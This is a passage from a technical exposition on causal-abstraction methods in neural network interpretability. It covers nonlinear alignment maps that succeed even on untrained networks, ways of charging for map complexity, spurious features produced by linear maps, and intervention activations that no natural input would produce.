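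To see what happens with maps that one can actually train, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. Their network was a perceptron with three layers of 16 units, and each of the four inputs was a vector of four numbers. Without interventions it was more than 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of map:

- the identity, which leaves the units as they are and only searches for the best units to swap,
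- an orthogonal matrix, which rotates and possibly reflects the activations, as in the original DAS,
- a reversible residual network (RevNet) with ten layers, which shifts one half of the vector by a function of the other, much like the coupling layers of NICE.

They tried three algorithms. One computes both equalities, one computes only the left one, and one stores $x_1$ and does everything else in a single later step.

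The identity map generally did worst. With the RevNet, IIA for the two equality algorithms was close to perfect in all three layers. With an orthogonal matrix, it dropped substantially in the third layer, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. Taken alone, that drop would suggest that the network uses the equalities in its first two layers and has merged them by the third.

The RevNet result is consistent with that inference. A flexible map attached to any layer that still contains the inputs in some form can compute the equalities itself. The RevNet's success in the third layer shows that the information is still there, but the matrix's failure shows that it is no longer in a form that a linear swap can change. The matrix's failure is more useful for finding where the computation happens.

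For the algorithm that stores $x_1$, all three kinds of map stayed at around 50%, about chance for a yes-or-no task. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to find one to the RevNet's limited capacity. Their additional experiments suggest that the hidden layers encode the identity of $x_1$, so missing information is probably not the cause.

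Capacity may matter more here because the algorithms require different computations after the swap. To swap an equality, $T$ can compute it from a single input's activations before the swap, so only two yes-or-no values need combining afterwards. When $x_1$ is swapped, the new $x_1$ from one input must be compared with the old $x_2$ from another, and each is a vector of four numbers. Either $T^{-1}$ performs that comparison or it must restore activations that the later layers can compare. Since trained maps of ordinary size don't fit every algorithm, a high IIA with such a map is somewhat informative, though it is hard to say how much.

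### Networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues then fitted maps to the first layer of the perceptron at different stages of its training, including before it began. In the best of five runs on the untrained perceptron, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% for the algorithm with both equalities. On the trained perceptron, IIA rose with the width of a one-layer RevNet and with the number of coordinates swapped.

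A random perceptron has not learned to compare its inputs. Its layer only mixes them, and the later layers turn the mixture into an arbitrary answer. The map must therefore have computed the equalities itself when it transformed the activations, and its inverse must have found activations from which the later layers produce the right answer.

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, where the answer is B, or ABBA, where it is A.

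Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of every size. Alignment was perfect in untrained models of all sizes, but in the two smallest it was worse after training. They suspect that small models saturate late in training, so that their activations all point in similar directions and the information is harder for the map to extract.

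They also followed the largest model through training. It began to master the task at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal matrix | approaches 100% only at the end and roughly follows the model's own accuracy |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | eventually reaches 100% |
| RevNet with 4 layers | near 100%, apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 8 layers | near 100% at every step, including before training |

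The dip may come from a phase in which the model mostly predicts common words without using the context, which would make the names harder to recover from its activations.

The eight-layer map scores practically the same on a model that has learned the task as on one with random weights, so its score is no evidence of what the model learned in training. Linear maps have this problem to some extent too. Sutter and colleagues point out that DAS scored above chance on random networks in earlier work. Their own orthogonal maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

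### Existence, training and new inputs

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that training can find it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the construction in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

Their experiments partly answer the objection. They measured IIA on held-out test inputs, and the maps still did well, even on untrained models. Memorizing cases could not have produced this result, so the maps must have learned rules, such as how to tell ABAB from ABBA. Good performance on new inputs shows that the map and the network together follow a rule, but it doesn't show which of them contributes it.

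The maps did fail, with low IIA, when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences. We would expect this if the map had learned, for each name, which activations make the upper layers output it. If the model really used the order of the names, the map should not have to learn this, because the model's own upper layers could turn the order and the two names into an answer. Holding out names is therefore a better test than holding out sentences, for the same reason that new combinations of digit and colour would have been a better test of the image flows.

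Another reply is based on how complex the map has to be. As training went on, increasingly simple maps were enough, and in the fully trained model an orthogonal matrix nearly sufficed. The required complexity thus reflected a change in the model that the IIA of the eight-layer map did not. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

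They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, as in the small GRUs, but allowing any map will turn up whatever variable the researcher looks for. Between these extremes, the researcher has to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no principled way to choose the balance. They advise deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the variable has a linear code.

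### Charging for complexity

Probing researchers faced the same problem some years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can also compute a variable that the network never computed. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate. None settled it, but each can be adapted to alignment maps.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. A control task gives every word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for "dog" and 3 for "run". The same kind of probe is then trained to predict these labels, which it can only do by memorizing them. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, while a small probe scores 95% and 60%. The small probe's result is more convincing because its accuracy depends less on memorization. Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied the method to causal abstraction in 2024.

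An untrained network can serve as a similar control, with the network randomized instead of the labels. The eight-layer map on Pythia scores no higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the orthogonal matrix scores much higher. The comparison is imperfect because training also changes the scale and spread of the activations. In the two smallest Pythia models, the untrained network was easier to fit, so subtracting its score would give a negative number.

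Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send a list of labels when the sender and receiver both have the activations. For a list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the sender transmits the first few directly, trains a probe on them, uses its predictions to compress the next batch, and then retrains on everything sent so far. Labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take almost no bits, and labels that it can only guess take one bit each. If one probe becomes reliable after 20 labels and another after 600, the totals are about 20 and 600 bits, although both may end up equally accurate. For an alignment map, the labels would be the algorithm's answers after each swap. A map that has to learn the task itself would usually need more examples and therefore more bits.

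Tiago Pimentel and colleagues propose a third option, which is to report the whole curve of accuracy against complexity instead of choosing a single level of complexity. The table for the largest Pythia model is a rough version of this curve. Before training, only the larger RevNets succeed, but by the end of training, accuracy is high for all but the simplest maps. Such curves let one compare two layers or two networks without deciding how much complexity is too much, unless the curves cross.

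Eastwood and colleagues added an explicitness score to the DCI metrics (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) that condenses such a curve into one number. Disentanglement is the score that was 0 for the code $(x+y,\; x-y)$. Completeness is high if a single coordinate accounts for each factor, and informativeness measures how accurately a probe predicts the factors. Explicitness depends on the area under the curve of the probe's error against its capacity. The score is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error, and it falls as reaching that error requires more capacity.

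For the sheared square, the layers with $c = 1$ and $c = 3$ both pass the test for nonlinear factorization with a map of the same form, but their error curves differ. A linear probe leaves 21% of the variance of $y$ unexplained at $c = 1$ and 71% at $c = 3$, while a quadratic probe leaves none in either case. The area under the error curve is more than three times as large for the stronger bend.

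All of these measures depend on which maps count as simple. That choice can make a large difference, as with the 64-unit GRUs that store a sequence by magnitude, on which a general multilayer probe failed and the peeling probe succeeded. Their code looks very complicated if maps are ranked by number of layers, but easy if repeated subtraction counts as one simple operation. A measure of complexity is most informative when there is some reason to think that the network's next layers could perform the operations it counts as simple.

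### Spurious features from a single matrix

Keeping the map simple doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026), in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control the verb, shows that a linear map can be badly misleading. A small model of that case shows how this happens.

Let $g$ be $-1$ for a masculine subject and $1$ for a feminine one, and suppose that it has no effect on the verb. Let $n$ be a direction that does control the verb, which is plural if $n > 0$. All the subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for "the man next to the counter" and for "the woman next to the counter". Now use the invertible linear map

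$$(g, n) \mapsto (u, w) = (g,\; n - 2g).$$

The map sends the man's activations $(-1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ and the woman's $(1, -1)$ to $(1, -3)$. Copying $u$ from the woman to the man gives $(1, 1)$, and undoing the map with $n = w + 2u$ gives $n = 3$, so the verb becomes plural. Copying $u$ from the man to the woman gives $n = -5$, and the verb stays singular. The two swaps wrongly suggest that the network gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones.

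The map works because its second coordinate, $n - 2g$, still contains the gender. If we had used $g$ and $n$ as coordinates, swapping $g$ would not have changed the verb. As with the look-up table, the swaps succeed only because $T$ fails to separate the variables. One can check for this fault by training a probe to predict the swapped variable from the coordinates that were not swapped. If the probe succeeds, the swap may have relied on a copy of the variable in those coordinates. But real networks often store a variable more than once, so a successful probe does not prove that the result is spurious.

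The values vary in real networks, which limits the trick. Suppose the map uses a number $k$ in place of 2, and $g$ differs by at least 1.8 between genders and by at most 0.2 within a gender. A swap between genders has to raise $n$ by more than 1, which requires $k > 0.56$. A swap within a gender must not change the verb, which requires $k < 5$, so any $k$ between these bounds works. The theorem in *Parasite Features* generalizes this argument. It guarantees a suitable linear map whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and the groups are compact enough for such a $k$ to exist.

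A rotation has less freedom, because it reads a variable and changes it along the same direction. If that direction makes an angle $\vartheta$ with $g$, a swap between inputs that differ by 2 in $g$ changes $n$ by $2\sin\vartheta\cos\vartheta$, which is at most 1. In the example, the swap can therefore raise $n$ from $-1$ only as far as 0. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations had some effect but did not align the features consistently. Their successful maps were a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates.

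The addition task is more worrying than the example in which gender controls a verb's number, which nobody would seriously propose, because a benchmark for interpretability methods lists the carry variable as plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute whether the ones digits add up to more than 9, and so whether to carry a 1 to the tens. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to do this, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

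The researchers then moved activations around in the map's two coordinates and recorded the model's answers. One diagonal separated the prompts with a carry from those without, and the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer. For a genuine feature, the subject's number in subject–verb agreement, the prompts lay inside the regions that produced their own answers. Deleting the two carry coordinates left addition accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after deleting two random directions. The model can evidently add without the carry coordinates, which is strong evidence that it does not normally use them, but not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

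They could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. This works like a control task, because no sensible algorithm for addition has such a variable. The result shows that the link between the carry and the tens digit came from the map, though the model may still compute a carry somewhere else or in a nonlinear form.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious such cases are. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions, in which a swap combines a direction that the later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't by itself discredit an intervention. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that point but argue that linking two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful even if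 the network uses both for other purposes.

### Activations that no input produces

The look-up table and the spurious plural both depend on activations that their inputs would never produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such activations are and when they matter.

Some displacement is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can lead outside almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. $T$ produces such a box if it separates one-dimensional factors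 that vary freely.

They also measured the displacement for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and applying a version of DAS that learns the size of its blocks. With each method, the distribution of altered activations differed from the natural one more than one natural sample differed from another.

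A displacement is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore it. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ changes nothing. Other displacements can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a layer with four activations feeds a unit that computes

$$\max(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4,\; 0).$$

Class A consists of the vectors $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B of $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The unit outputs 0 for all four. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the first vector of class B gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and this output alone makes the network answer "A". The network never uses this unit on natural inputs, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the difference vector encodes the class.

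Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the altered activations give the right answer in one context but, in another, give a third, wrong answer that unaltered activations would not have given. An experimenter who tests only the first context would miss this harm, and testing every context isn't feasible.

As a partial remedy, they add a penalty when they train the alignment map. Let $\alpha'$ be the activations after a swap, and $\bar\alpha$ the average of natural activations for inputs whose variables have the values that the swap was supposed to produce. The penalty is

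$$\tfrac12\,\|\alpha' - \bar\alpha\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\alpha', \bar\alpha),$$

where the second term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on the penalty reduced the displacement without lowering IIA.

The researchers tested a modified form on artificial data with ten classes. Training on the penalty alone cut the displacement along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes unseen in training. Across 30 runs, the displacement during training accounted for 73% of the variance in how well the maps transferred. This supports the idea that displacement is a warning sign, at least in a simple setting. They stress that a smaller displacement doesn't rule out hidden routes like the one above. The average can itself be an unnatural target.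 For example, if the inputs vary in an angle that the algorithm ignores, and the network stores this angle on a circle, the average lies near the circle's centre.

Grant and colleagues use the penalty only with linear maps, but a strict version would also rule out the trick in the proof of Theorem 1. Suppose every swap must produce the activations of some real input with the right values. The network then gives the same output as it does for that input, so IIA cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy on such inputs, and a network with random weights fails. But we still could not tell which algorithm a trained network uses. A wide, smooth, injective layer has a separating map for any set of factors that vary freely and describe the input completely, and every swap under such a map produces natural activations. If the network is accurate, algorithms built on quite different factors would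 therefore all pass.
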